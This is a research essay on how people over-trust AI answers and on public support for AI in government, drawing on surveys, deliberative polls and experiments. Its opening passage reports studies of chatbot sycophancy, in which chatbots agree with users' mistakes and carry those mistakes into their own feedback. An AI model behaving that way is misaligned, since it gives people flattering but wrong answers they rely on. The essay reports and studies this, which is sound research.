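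Longer or more practical teaching may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes an AI literacy lesson that improved how pupils managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. Lessons on AI may not solve the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which users' mistakes carried over into the AI's answers, lowering the quality of both the AI's feedback and the users' final work. Training users in AI and in writing prompts made the AI less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking directly, but mistakes still spread.

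A chatbot asked to check a user's reasoning may repeat the user's error with a confident explanation. People who know the subject make fewer errors in their prompts, so studying chemistry might improve a person's use of AI on chemistry questions more than a course on AI would. Koyuturk and colleagues did not test that comparison.

### Overrating one's own checking

The people who know AI best may also be too sure that they have checked it properly. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. The researchers planted no errors, but ChatGPT alone got about six of the 20 wrong.

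Participants solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI, but they thought they had solved 16.50. Two thirds of participants had a degree, so education did not prevent overestimation in this group. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74, about four more than it did. Some of their confidence in themselves probably came from their confidence in ChatGPT.

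People who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which covers the published version of the study and its second experiment, reports the same link. Most users prompted ChatGPT only once per question, and many pasted the question in and accepted the answer. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so participants had a reason to judge their performance carefully.

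The link between AI literacy and overconfidence may have a simpler explanation. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy by having people rate themselves on a 31-item questionnaire after the task. Some people rate themselves highly on most things, and they would report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the logic problems. Since self-ratings barely correlate with tested knowledge of AI, the experiment does not show that people who really understand AI are more overconfident.

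There is stronger evidence that AI users in general are overconfident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong.

The same person can catch more errors and overrate their own checking. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in a year of bookkeeping. One bookkeeper catches three of them, knows that she misses a lot, and passes everything to a colleague, who catches four more, leaving three. A more skilled bookkeeper catches five, believes he has caught nearly all of them, and passes nothing on, so five errors remain in his accounts even though he is the better checker.

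How much people check AI answers may also depend on whether they are confident in the AI or in their own skills. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI. All of them used AI at least once a week. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, such as verifying and refining its answers, while workers who were more confident in their own skills reported more.

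That fits the experiments, in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. But Lee and colleagues relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking, and the logic problems show that such self-assessments can be unreliable. The skilled bookkeeper, for example, would have reported plenty of critical thinking.

### Officials and doctors as the human check

Governments that use algorithms often leave the final decision to an official, who is supposed to catch the mistakes. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested how well this might work with three experiments in the Netherlands, all run before ChatGPT was released. The first two involved 605 and 904 members of the public, in a setting where ordinary citizens can make the decisions. The third involved 1,345 civil servants.

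Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of the three experiments, meaning that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This does not show that people resisted bad advice, since those who followed it equally often from both sources would also show no difference.

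The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and resisting it when it doesn't. They found it in the second experiment, where members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a human had made the prediction.

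An official who corrects an algorithm's mistakes more often for one group than another could make a fair algorithm unfair. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20 families for fraud, ten from a minority and ten from the majority. The official overrules seven of the mistakes about majority families and three of those about minority families. This corrects half the errors, so the official's record looks respectable, but seven innocent minority families still face an investigation, compared with three majority families.

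The civil servants showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested them shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. The two suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but they did not test any civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Professional training or a wish to look fair to researchers could also explain the result, and any effect of the scandal may fade as officials forget it or retire.

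More recent experiments have tested other people who must check a machine as part of their work. The West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about aircraft less than half as often as young civilians did. Earlier research that Puppart and Aru cite gave some reason to hope that knowledge of AI would help doctors. In that research, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who called themselves "extremely familiar".

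*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

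Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, scores probably fell further in the three with planted errors. The trial had no group of doctors without the AI training, so the course may have reduced the harm, but doctors with a medical degree and twenty hours of teaching about AI still did worse when the advice was flawed.

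## Education and support for AI in government

Officials have to check an algorithm's work only where a government has decided to use one, and voters have some influence over that decision. Since 2019, researchers in many countries have surveyed people on which uses of AI in government they would accept, from routine paperwork to replacing politicians. More educated people tend to be slightly more supportive of AI in routine administration. The gap seems to shrink as the AI is given more power, and in one American poll the least educated people were the most supportive of letting AI make policy.

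### Eight reasons to use an algorithm

In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) analysed the largest of these surveys, which covered 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries. The Canadians answered in May and June 2019 and the Europeans in March and April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Participants first read that a government might use algorithms instead of human decision makers to choose which tax returns to audit, which small businesses get a loan, who goes first in a hospital waiting room or who receives extra money for university. They then judged whether each of eight reasons for doing this was acceptable. Five concerned efficiency, such as faster or cheaper decisions, and three concerned fairness, such as keeping officials' biases out.

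The most popular reason was reducing fraud against the government, which 64% accepted. Saving time was the only reason that fewer than half accepted, at 47%. On average, people accepted 4.44 of the eight reasons, but 19% accepted all of them and another 19% accepted none. The share who accepted at least five ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. But differences between countries explained only about 2% of the variation in people's scores, far less than for support for government by human experts.

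Sidhu and colleagues converted the number of accepted reasons to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared people of the same age, gender, income and political outlook. Highly educated people scored 0.08 higher than people with little education, a difference of about two thirds of one reason. People on low incomes scored 0.08 lower than others, women scored 0.04 lower than men, and the oldest person scored 0.15 higher than the youngest.

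The researchers counted "not sure" as a refusal to accept a reason, which could have exaggerated the education gap if people with less schooling were more hesitant but no more opposed. However, the results were much the same when they treated "not sure" as a neutral answer.

Sidhu and colleagues did not predict the direction of the link with education, because educated people might see more of the technology's promise or more of its dangers. One well-known danger is that an algorithm can copy the prejudices in its data, as critics have found in American criminal justice. If educated people had this in mind, they should have been less persuaded by the fairness reasons. But education had about the same link with the fairness reasons as with the efficiency reasons. By contrast, right-wing people were more likely to accept the efficiency reasons, and left-wing people the fairness reasons. People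 with populist, anti-elite views were less likely to accept the fairness reasons.

### Simple and complex tasks

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a survey conducted in Britain and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration, from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). The analysis covers 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan.

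| Task | Country | Average support | Extra support among graduates | Extra support among graduates with the same attitudes to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Britain | 2.72 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Complex | Britain | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Simple | Japan | 3.08 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Complex | Japan | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Both columns on graduates compare people of the same age, gender, political leaning, trust and willingness to take risks. All the gaps are statistically significant except the 0.12 gap for complex tasks in Britain.

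The scale is four points long, so dividing the gaps by four makes them comparable with the European and Canadian results. Graduates' extra support is then between 0.05 and 0.11, close to the 0.08 that Sidhu and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because Pickering and colleagues compared graduates with everyone else rather than with the least educated. Even so, the arrival of chatbots does not seem to have changed the link between education and support much.

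The last column adjusts for whether people found AI frightening, thought it had many benefits and felt they knew how it could help them. This cut graduates' extra support by more than half in Britain and by about a quarter in Japan. Much of the link between education and support in Britain therefore reflects a general liking for AI that is more common among graduates. University may have led graduates to like AI, or people who like new technology may be more likely to go to university.

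People who agreed with the statement "I know how AI technology can help me", a rough self-rating of AI literacy, were more supportive in both countries. The OECD's 2026 Trust Survey similarly found that people who knew more about AI were more optimistic about governments using it. When Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge, they mostly found the opposite, but not for calculation and checking, which make up much of public administration.

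Trust in government mattered at least as much as a degree. In Britain, support for AI on simple tasks rose by 0.13 with each step up a seven-point trust scale, so the most trusting people scored about 0.8 higher than the least trusting. The OECD also found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. But people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic, so this is another pattern among individuals that does not hold across countries.

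The analysis excludes respondents who left a relevant question unanswered, roughly a quarter of the original British sample and a sixth of the Japanese one. These people may have been less sure about AI than the rest. Both surveys were also online, which probably favours people comfortable with technology.

### From paperwork to parliament

Administration is only the mildest use of AI in government. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 people in Germany to rate six uses on a five-point scale. The AI would:

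- perform routine administrative tasks;
- perform complex administrative tasks;
- help to prepare political decisions, for example in ministries;
- assist members of parliament with their decisions;
- take decisions that politicians would otherwise take;
- compete in elections, as an AI had already done in a Tokyo district's race for mayor.

Average support fell as the AI's authority rose, and it was above the midpoint of the scale only for routine administration. About 10% of respondents scored at or above the midpoint on support for AI replacing politicians.

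König then analysed the six uses in three pairs: administration, assistance with political decisions, and the replacement of politicians. People with more formal education were clearly more supportive of AI in administration. Education had no comparably clear link to support for the other two pairs.

König suggests that educated people may welcome AI in administration because automation threatens their jobs less. König's survey took place before ChatGPT, which can do much office work. If job security were the main reason, the gap in support between graduates and others should have narrowed once chatbots spread. Pickering and colleagues still found a gap in 2024, which counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because they surveyed different countries.

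General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for AI in administration and in assisting political decisions. More educated people tended to be more optimistic, so König's analysis, which compares people with equal optimism, may understate how much more they support these uses.

Optimism mattered less than half as much for replacing politicians. Here people's idea of what democracy should be was more important. König measured support for five such ideas:

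| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Competing views, and decisions that people can keep challenging | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics that gives people whatever they currently want, with every view equally valid | Higher |
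| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with governing and need no firm convictions | Higher |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best decisions through knowledge | No link |

The liberal-democratic idea had the strongest link. König's explanation is that an AI finds the best way to reach goals that someone has already set, while democratic politics is partly an argument about what the goals should be. For instance, software could design the cheapest bus network that puts 95% of people within ten minutes' walk of a stop, but it could not settle whether the town should spend more or less on buses. People who value that argument have more to lose than people who think of politics as delivering results, who may not mind who or what delivers them.

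This link is less robust than the others, since it was no longer statistically significant when König combined all six uses into one scale. Even for replacing politicians, the full set of traits explained only 16% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 41% for administration.

Education could also affect support for AI rule by shaping how people think of democracy. If the politically sophisticated Finns who supported representative democracy also value open disagreement, König's results suggest they would be less willing than others to let an AI replace politicians. This is a guess, because König measured interest in politics but not knowledge of it.

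### Does liking experts mean liking AI?

One might expect educated people to favour government by AI, on the grounds that they favour government by experts and that government by AI is a kind of government by experts.

The evidence that educated people favour expert rule is weak. Surveys found only a slight link, or none, between education and support for government by experts.

König found no link between technocratic views and support for any of the three pairs of AI uses after accounting for people's other views. König had expected a link because several scholars have described government by AI as technocratic, and it seems reasonable in theory to see AI rule as a kind of expert rule. People with technocratic views were at first more likely to support using AI to assist political decisions, but this link disappeared among people with the same general opinion of AI.

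König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. That would make sense if they admire a person's career, like that of the headmaster in the Austrian experiment on ministers. An AI has no such career, and a committee can't make it explain itself under threat of dismissal.

König measured technocratic views with only three statements. People's answers to them were not very consistent with each other, and a noisy measure makes real links look weaker. One of the statements alone predicted slightly more support for AI, as did a combination of two. The evidence therefore rules out a strong link between technocratic views and support for AI better than it rules out a weak one.

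Even if both claims were true as tendencies, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose that education has a correlation of 0.3 with liking expert rule, and liking expert rule has a correlation of 0.3 with liking AI rule. Mathematically, the correlation between education and liking AI rule could then be anything from −0.82 to 1, because the possible values are

0.3 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.09 ± 0.91

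If education affected support for AI rule only by making people more favorable to experts, the correlation would be 0.09, which is too small to show up reliably in a survey of 400 people. If education also made people more attached to elections or more alert to software errors, the correlation could easily be negative. Someone with a doctorate in public health might want epidemiologists to run the health ministry but strongly oppose having a chatbot run it.

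### Parliamentary seats for an algorithm

König's respondents were much less enthusiastic about AI rule than some headlines suggest. *European Tech Insights 2021*, from Spain's IE University, reported the best-known figure, that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to NBC Washington. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

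The question asked how people would feel about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data "to maximise your interests". As König points out, people who simply want fewer politicians could say yes. The question also described the AI as serving the respondent's interests, which no one can guarantee of a real system. The published answers to this question have no "don't know" category, although those to many other questions in the survey do.

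IE University also asked whether people would prefer a human or an AI to make particular decisions about them. In Europe, 30% chose the AI for approving their welfare payments and 33% for approving a visa to work abroad. In Germany, 45% supported giving parliamentary seats to an AI, but only 24% wanted one to decide on their welfare payments. Many respondents were more likely expressing dissatisfaction with members of parliament than trust in AI, since it would be strange to trust a system with national laws but not with a benefit claim.

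Other wordings have produced far lower figures:

| What people supported | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer members of parliament, with an AI in their seats | Europe, 2021 | 51% |
| An AI, not a human, deciding on their welfare payments | Europe, 2021 | 30% |
| An AI making important decisions about running the country | Europe, 2019 | About 25% |
| Algorithms, not humans, judging them | Europe, 2019 | 16% |

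The 25% comes from IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Support for AI rule may have grown between 2019 and 2021, but it is unlikely to have doubled in two years, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The 16% comes from a survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, described by Sidhu and colleagues, in which people chose between two statements, one praising algorithms as more objective and the other expressing unease about computers making decisions about them. The second was chosen by 64%.

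IE University broke down its result by country and age but not by education. About 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 wanted the algorithm in parliament, and most people over 55 were against it. In Sidhu and colleagues' survey, older people were more willing than younger ones to accept the reasons for using algorithms in administration. If the age pattern can reverse depending on the question, the education pattern might too.

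### Young American voters

A 2025 poll breaks its answers down by education. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes the survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, which ran from 31 October to 2 November. The Heartland Institute, a conservative American think tank, sponsored the poll, and its Emerging Issues Center helped conduct it.

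The poll asked about three proposals, all on the condition that AI continued to improve. An advanced AI system would control most public policy decisions in place of most human lawmakers, determine people's rights under a revised Constitution, or command all the world's largest militaries in order to reduce deaths from war. These are the shares who strongly or somewhat supported each one:

| Highest education | People | Public policy | Rights | Militaries |
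|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 86 | 70% | 65% | 56% |
| High school diploma | 462 | 48% | 39% | 37% |
| Some college | 325 | 37% | 30% | 28% |
| College degree | 442 | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Graduate degree | 173 | 34% | 33% | 35% |

Less educated voters were much more willing to hand power to AI, the reverse of the pattern for administration. Support fell with education only up to the level of some college. Beyond that, more education made little difference to views on policy or rights, and support for AI command of the militaries rose slightly among people with degrees.

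The highest figures are the least reliable. The 70% comes from only 86 people, so it could be off by about ten points either way through chance alone, and a few people clicking the top answer without reading would change it a lot. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 14-point gap between the 462 people with a high school diploma and the 442 with a college degree.

But these are raw percentages, and the groups differ in more than schooling. Support for AI control of policy was 53% among people aged 25 to 29 and 27% among those aged 35 to 39. People in their late thirties have had more time to finish a degree, so age may explain some of the education gap. Support also varied widely by religion and politics. It was 54% among people for whom religion was very important and 22% among those for whom it was not at all important.

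Among current students in higher education, 57% supported AI control of policy, compared with 35% of everyone else. Students' support was higher than that of any age group, so youth alone cannot explain it. Students may use AI more than other people, or they may have answered more carelessly. Either way, the poll does not clearly support the idea that time in education makes people wary of AI rule.

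The policy question also opened with statements that some people had suggested a bigger role for AI and that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, but it included no reason to oppose the proposal. This introduction probably raises support, perhaps most among people who had not thought about the subject. If those people tend to have less schooling, the wording would widen the gap in support between education levels.

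Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute saw the results as evidence of an "AI strong man mentality" among young people whom traditional institutions had disappointed. The poll's tables fit this explanation poorly. Support for AI control of policy was 57% among people who strongly approved of President Trump and 24% among those who strongly disapproved. If disappointment with government were the main reason, people who disliked the president should have been more eager to replace the people in power. Someone can admire a president and despise Congress, but König also found little evidence that political discontent leads to support for AI rule.

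The American poll differs from the other surveys in its country, age range, wording and lack of adjustment, so it cannot show that education's effect reverses when AI gains more power. Comparisons within a single survey give better evidence that the link weakens. König found a clear education gap for administration but not for political decisions. In Pickering and colleagues' survey, the gap between graduates and others was about a third smaller for complex tasks than for simple ones, in both Britain and Japan.

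### Who has the right to decide?

Support for AI falls as its authority rises partly because people care about more than good results. Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy, or reasons to accept a government's right to decide: citizens had a say in the decision, the process was fair and open, and the results are good. According to Pickering and colleagues, AI can do well on results but does poorly on the other two, because nobody elects an algorithm and few people can follow how it reaches a decision.

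In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment in Germany on decision-making in the European Union, varying how far AI systems and human politicians shared the work. Sidhu and colleagues report that people tended to see decision-making as illegitimate when the AI decided alone, but not when humans and AI decided together. König concludes that people may reject an AI even if it produces better results.

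British research has produced similar findings. Pickering and colleagues report that Haesevoets and others found that people trusted AI almost as much as human experts to produce good results, but strongly preferred a human to make the final decision. In Japan, Aoki found that people trusted AI-assisted decisions more when told that humans were still involved.

Keeping a human in charge may reassure people more than it protects them, since even trained doctors did worse when an AI's advice contained planted errors. People who support AI in the benefits office because an official signs every decision are relying on that official to notice mistakes. Graduates are more supportive of AI in administration, so they may rely on this safeguard more often than others.

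### When the other party is in charge

People's willingness to hand a decision to AI also depends on which human would otherwise make it. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel tested this in the summer of 2024 by asking about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the main interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its chair at the time, Jerome Powell, suited the test because a Republican president, Donald Trump, had first appointed him and a Democrat, Joe Biden, had reappointed him.

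The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some people that a president from their own party had appointed Powell, and tell others that a president from the opposing party had. The second group was more supportive of giving the decision to AI. Among people who changed their minds about which side Powell was on because of what they read, the researchers estimate that support for AI rose by over 45%.

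This estimate applies only to people whose beliefs the information changed. Suppose the information changes the minds of 20 people in every 100 about whose side Powell is on, and support for AI rises by five percentage points overall. If the whole rise comes from those 20 people, support among them has gone up by 25 points. Researchers use this calculation because some people ignore the information and others already believed it, but the result is always larger than the average effect on everyone.

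An earlier American experiment found a similar pattern with race instead of party. Miller and Keiser, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, asked about automatic cameras that catch drivers who run red lights. Black Americans supported the cameras more than white Americans did, specifically when the researchers drew attention to how well the local police represented their racial group. In both experiments, people seem to have compared the machine with a particular human they might not trust to be fair.

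Political knowledge could affect this reaction in two ways. People who follow politics are more likely to know which side is in charge, so they may turn to AI without prompting when their opponents hold power. But a well-informed person would already know that presidents of both parties had chosen Powell, so reading about only one of them should not change that person's mind. The published summary of *Ad Machina* gives no results by education or political knowledge.

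If people do prefer AI to their political opponents, the link between education and support for AI in government could change with an election. American graduates lean towards the Democrats, so they should support AI more when Republicans govern. But in the Heartland poll, which took place while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, 35% of people who had voted for the Democrat Kamala Harris in 2024 supported AI control of policy, compared with 48% of Trump voters. The poll and the experiment are compatible, because the experiment reminded people of a particular president, while the poll proposed taking power from most lawmakers, whatever their party.

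## What happens to support when people learn more

Surveys can link education to support for AI, but experiments are better at showing what learning itself changes. In these experiments, researchers measure people's opinions, inform only some of them, and then measure everyone's opinions again. Learning about AI in government raises or lowers support for it, depending on what people learn. The change is sometimes larger than the gap between graduates and non-graduates in the surveys.

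### A day of discussion in Norway

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public before and after they study and discuss an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its purpose as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Participants read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts. Their average opinions often shift substantially, and they usually know more at the end.

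Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, report a deliberative poll in Norway, with Fishkin as one of the researchers. It covered three decisions in which the authorities might use AI:

- where to settle refugees who have received permission to stay;
- which people on sick leave the welfare agency, NAV, should invite to a meeting about returning to work;
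- which prisoners to release on parole.

According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, and 207 of them (fewer than 1%) took part. Of these, 118 deliberated at one of two events in June and September 2022. The other 89 were a control group and answered the same questions twice without deliberating in between. The 207 resembled the rest of the sample in gender, income and place of birth, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and they were more likely to have voted.

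On the day, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. Each group discussed the topic and voted on which questions to put to a panel of experts, and a moderator asked the most popular ones. They then repeated the process with new discussion points. Before and after, people rated their support for each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

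| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 1.00 |
| Placing refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.94 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.85 |

The last column shows how much more the participants' support rose than the control group's. Support rose by nearly a full point for all three uses. Each estimate could be off by about half a point either way, so the differences between the uses mean little. Participants began slightly opposed to using AI in parole decisions and ended slightly in favour. The figures in the column differ slightly from what the averages imply, apparently because the researchers left out people who had skipped a question. The supplement also seems to have swapped the labels for parole and refugees in its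 list of estimates, so the table here follows the averages.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the effects would be between 0.14 and 0.17. In the survey of Canada and 15 European countries, highly educated people scored 0.08 higher than people with little education. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a day of reading and discussion seems to have shifted support by more than the gap between the two education groups.

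Other Norwegian surveys fit this result. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* ("Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), a page from the research project behind the poll, reports that both citizens' knowledge of AI and their support for using it in the public sector have risen since 2018. The project also surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators rated their own knowledge of AI highest and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees. These are only correlations, and administrators may support AI because it would save them work.

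### Did the briefing cause the rise?

Arnesen and colleagues attribute the rise in support to what participants learned about the three uses. Compared with the control group, participants' ratings of their own knowledge rose by about 0.4 on a five-point scale for AI, and by about 0.5 for how the authorities currently place refugees and choose whom to invite to sick-leave meetings. But the event raised both self-rated knowledge and support, which does not prove that one caused the other, and self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know.

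The briefing's description of current practice may have mattered most. Someone who imagines that officials carefully weigh every refugee's prospects will see an algorithm as a loss. If the briefing shows them that the existing method is cruder, they may see the algorithm as an improvement without thinking any better of AI. This would explain why support rose about equally for three very different decisions. If so, the result depends on how the briefing described the officials as well as the algorithm.

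The participants read the material, discussed it with strangers and listened to experts at one event. The control group did none of these things, so the comparison measures their combined effect. The experts may have reassured participants, or participants may have wanted to seem open-minded after spending a day with researchers. It was easy to seem open-minded because the questions were about whether the authorities should be open to using AI, not whether AI should make the final decision.

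One way to settle the matter would be to give some groups briefings mostly about errors and others briefings mostly about benefits. An American experiment did something close to this, though with individuals and much shorter texts.

### Working for an algorithm and reading about AI

*The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023) is a plan to test whether personal experience or information changes people's views on AI in public policy. Two researchers registered it, along with their predictions, before collecting any data. In February 2023, they recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk for what looked like ordinary paid jobs.

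The workers first answered a survey that included questions on using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions. Three days later, the researchers offered each worker one of two jobs. One paid $3 and was supposedly for people good at seeing the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. Some workers read that an algorithm had chosen their job, and others read that a staff member had. In fact, the researchers assigned the jobs at random, and both involved the same work.

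The workers rated the tone of eight comments by experts. For some workers, seven of the eight comments were positive about AI, for example saying that it might judge more consistently than tired or emotional humans. For others, seven were negative, for example warning of racial discrimination. The rest read about the future of fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers about eight public decisions, including parole, food stamps, visas and police patrols. The researchers analysed answers from 1,502 people.

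Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these answers. Estimated effects on the combined scale ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, and none was statistically significant. It also made no difference whether the algorithm had given the worker the good job or the bad one. The workers had noticed who their boss was, though, because those who worked for the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort. They seem not to have connected a disappointing job offer with the question of who should allocate food stamps. Years of dealing with algorithms might have a larger effect than one short job.

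Reading about AI did change people's views:

- Positive comments raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the combined scale, compared with reading about fashion. People who had been sceptical at the start moved too.
- Negative comments lowered support, but by less. They mainly affected people who had been favourable to AI, and hardly moved those who were already sceptical.

Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read the positive comments than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among people who had read the negative ones. Views on food stamps and homeless shelters also shifted, but views on parole and restraining orders, where support had been lowest from the start, barely changed.

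The effect of the eight short negative comments was larger, at least for a week, than the difference in support between workers with more and less education. But the experiment took place when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and when Democrats and Republicans held similar views on AI in public policy. People with firmer opinions are probably harder to persuade.

The American results make it more plausible that the content of the briefing contributed to the rise in Norwegian support, since people moved in whichever direction their reading pointed. Yet Norwegians changed their minds about parole, while the comments Americans read did not change theirs. The Norwegians spent a day on three specific decisions, whereas the Americans read general remarks about AI. People may need to learn how a particular system would work before they change their minds about using it in decisions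 about imprisonment.

### Good news and bad news about the same system

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, more precisely varied what people learned. They showed 1,198 people in Britain three short descriptions of how a government might work, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Everyone responded to all three, giving 3,594 sets of answers to analyze.

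Each description came in one of five versions. In the first, officials did the work by hand, slowly and with some mistakes. In the second, an AI did it with clear benefits, such as faster refunds or more consistent decisions. The other three repeated these benefits and added a problem. After reading each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens were losing control, both from 1 to 7. The averages were:

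| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state can no longer manage without the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can hardly challenge its decisions | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can tell how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Descriptions of AI's benefits raised trust by half a point and also made people feel less in control. Adding one problem to the description lowered trust by about a point, more than cancelling the gain.

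People also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After reading about officials, 45.4% wanted more, compared with 23% after reading about the benefits of AI, perhaps because the government in that description already used a lot of it. After reading about any of the problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less.

The researchers first tested the descriptions on 301 other people, asking how much they agreed that the government could no longer function without AI. The version that described only benefits raised agreement by 0.81 points, and the version about dependence raised it by 1.57. People seem to suspect that a state that relies on a useful system will have trouble giving it up, even when the description doesn't say so. This may be why even the benefits-only version made people feel less in control.

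The wording probably exaggerates these effects. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people had just read that AI made decisions quicker. One of the questions about control mentioned "anonymous forces", and the tax description about unchallengeable decisions referred to an "anonymous machine". The experiment also compared a very badly run AI with mildly flawed officials. In the tax description about dependence, the state had already dismissed most of its experts, and nobody could find the cause of past errors. The descriptions of officials mentioned delays and inconsistency, but none said that citizens had no way to appeal.

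Reactions also depended on the service. In welfare, where officials took four to six weeks to process a claim, the benefits of AI raised trust by 0.67, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. In welfare, two of the three problems, dependence and decisions that are hard to challenge, did not significantly lower trust compared with the officials. People may tolerate more problems with a system that pays them in a day when they would otherwise wait up to six weeks.

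Wuttke and colleagues did not estimate whether more educated people reacted differently, but their findings suggest that education could raise or lower support for AI in government. A civil engineering student who hears mostly about the efficiency of automated systems might come to favour it more, while a law student who spends a term on the right of appeal might come to favour it less, even though both would be better informed about it.

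### Liking AI more and delegating less

Since 2023, researchers have run several more deliberative polls on AI. Most concern products and not government, but they show what happens to people's willingness to hand over decisions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a forum in November 2025 in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record the wearer's surroundings and have an AI assistant built in. Before the event, 38.2% thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives. Afterwards, 47.2% did. Yet they became more opposed to letting the glasses act on their own:

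| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The glasses decide for themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The AI assistant decides how people may use the glasses in public | 21.5% | 19.6% | 60.1% | 65.5% |

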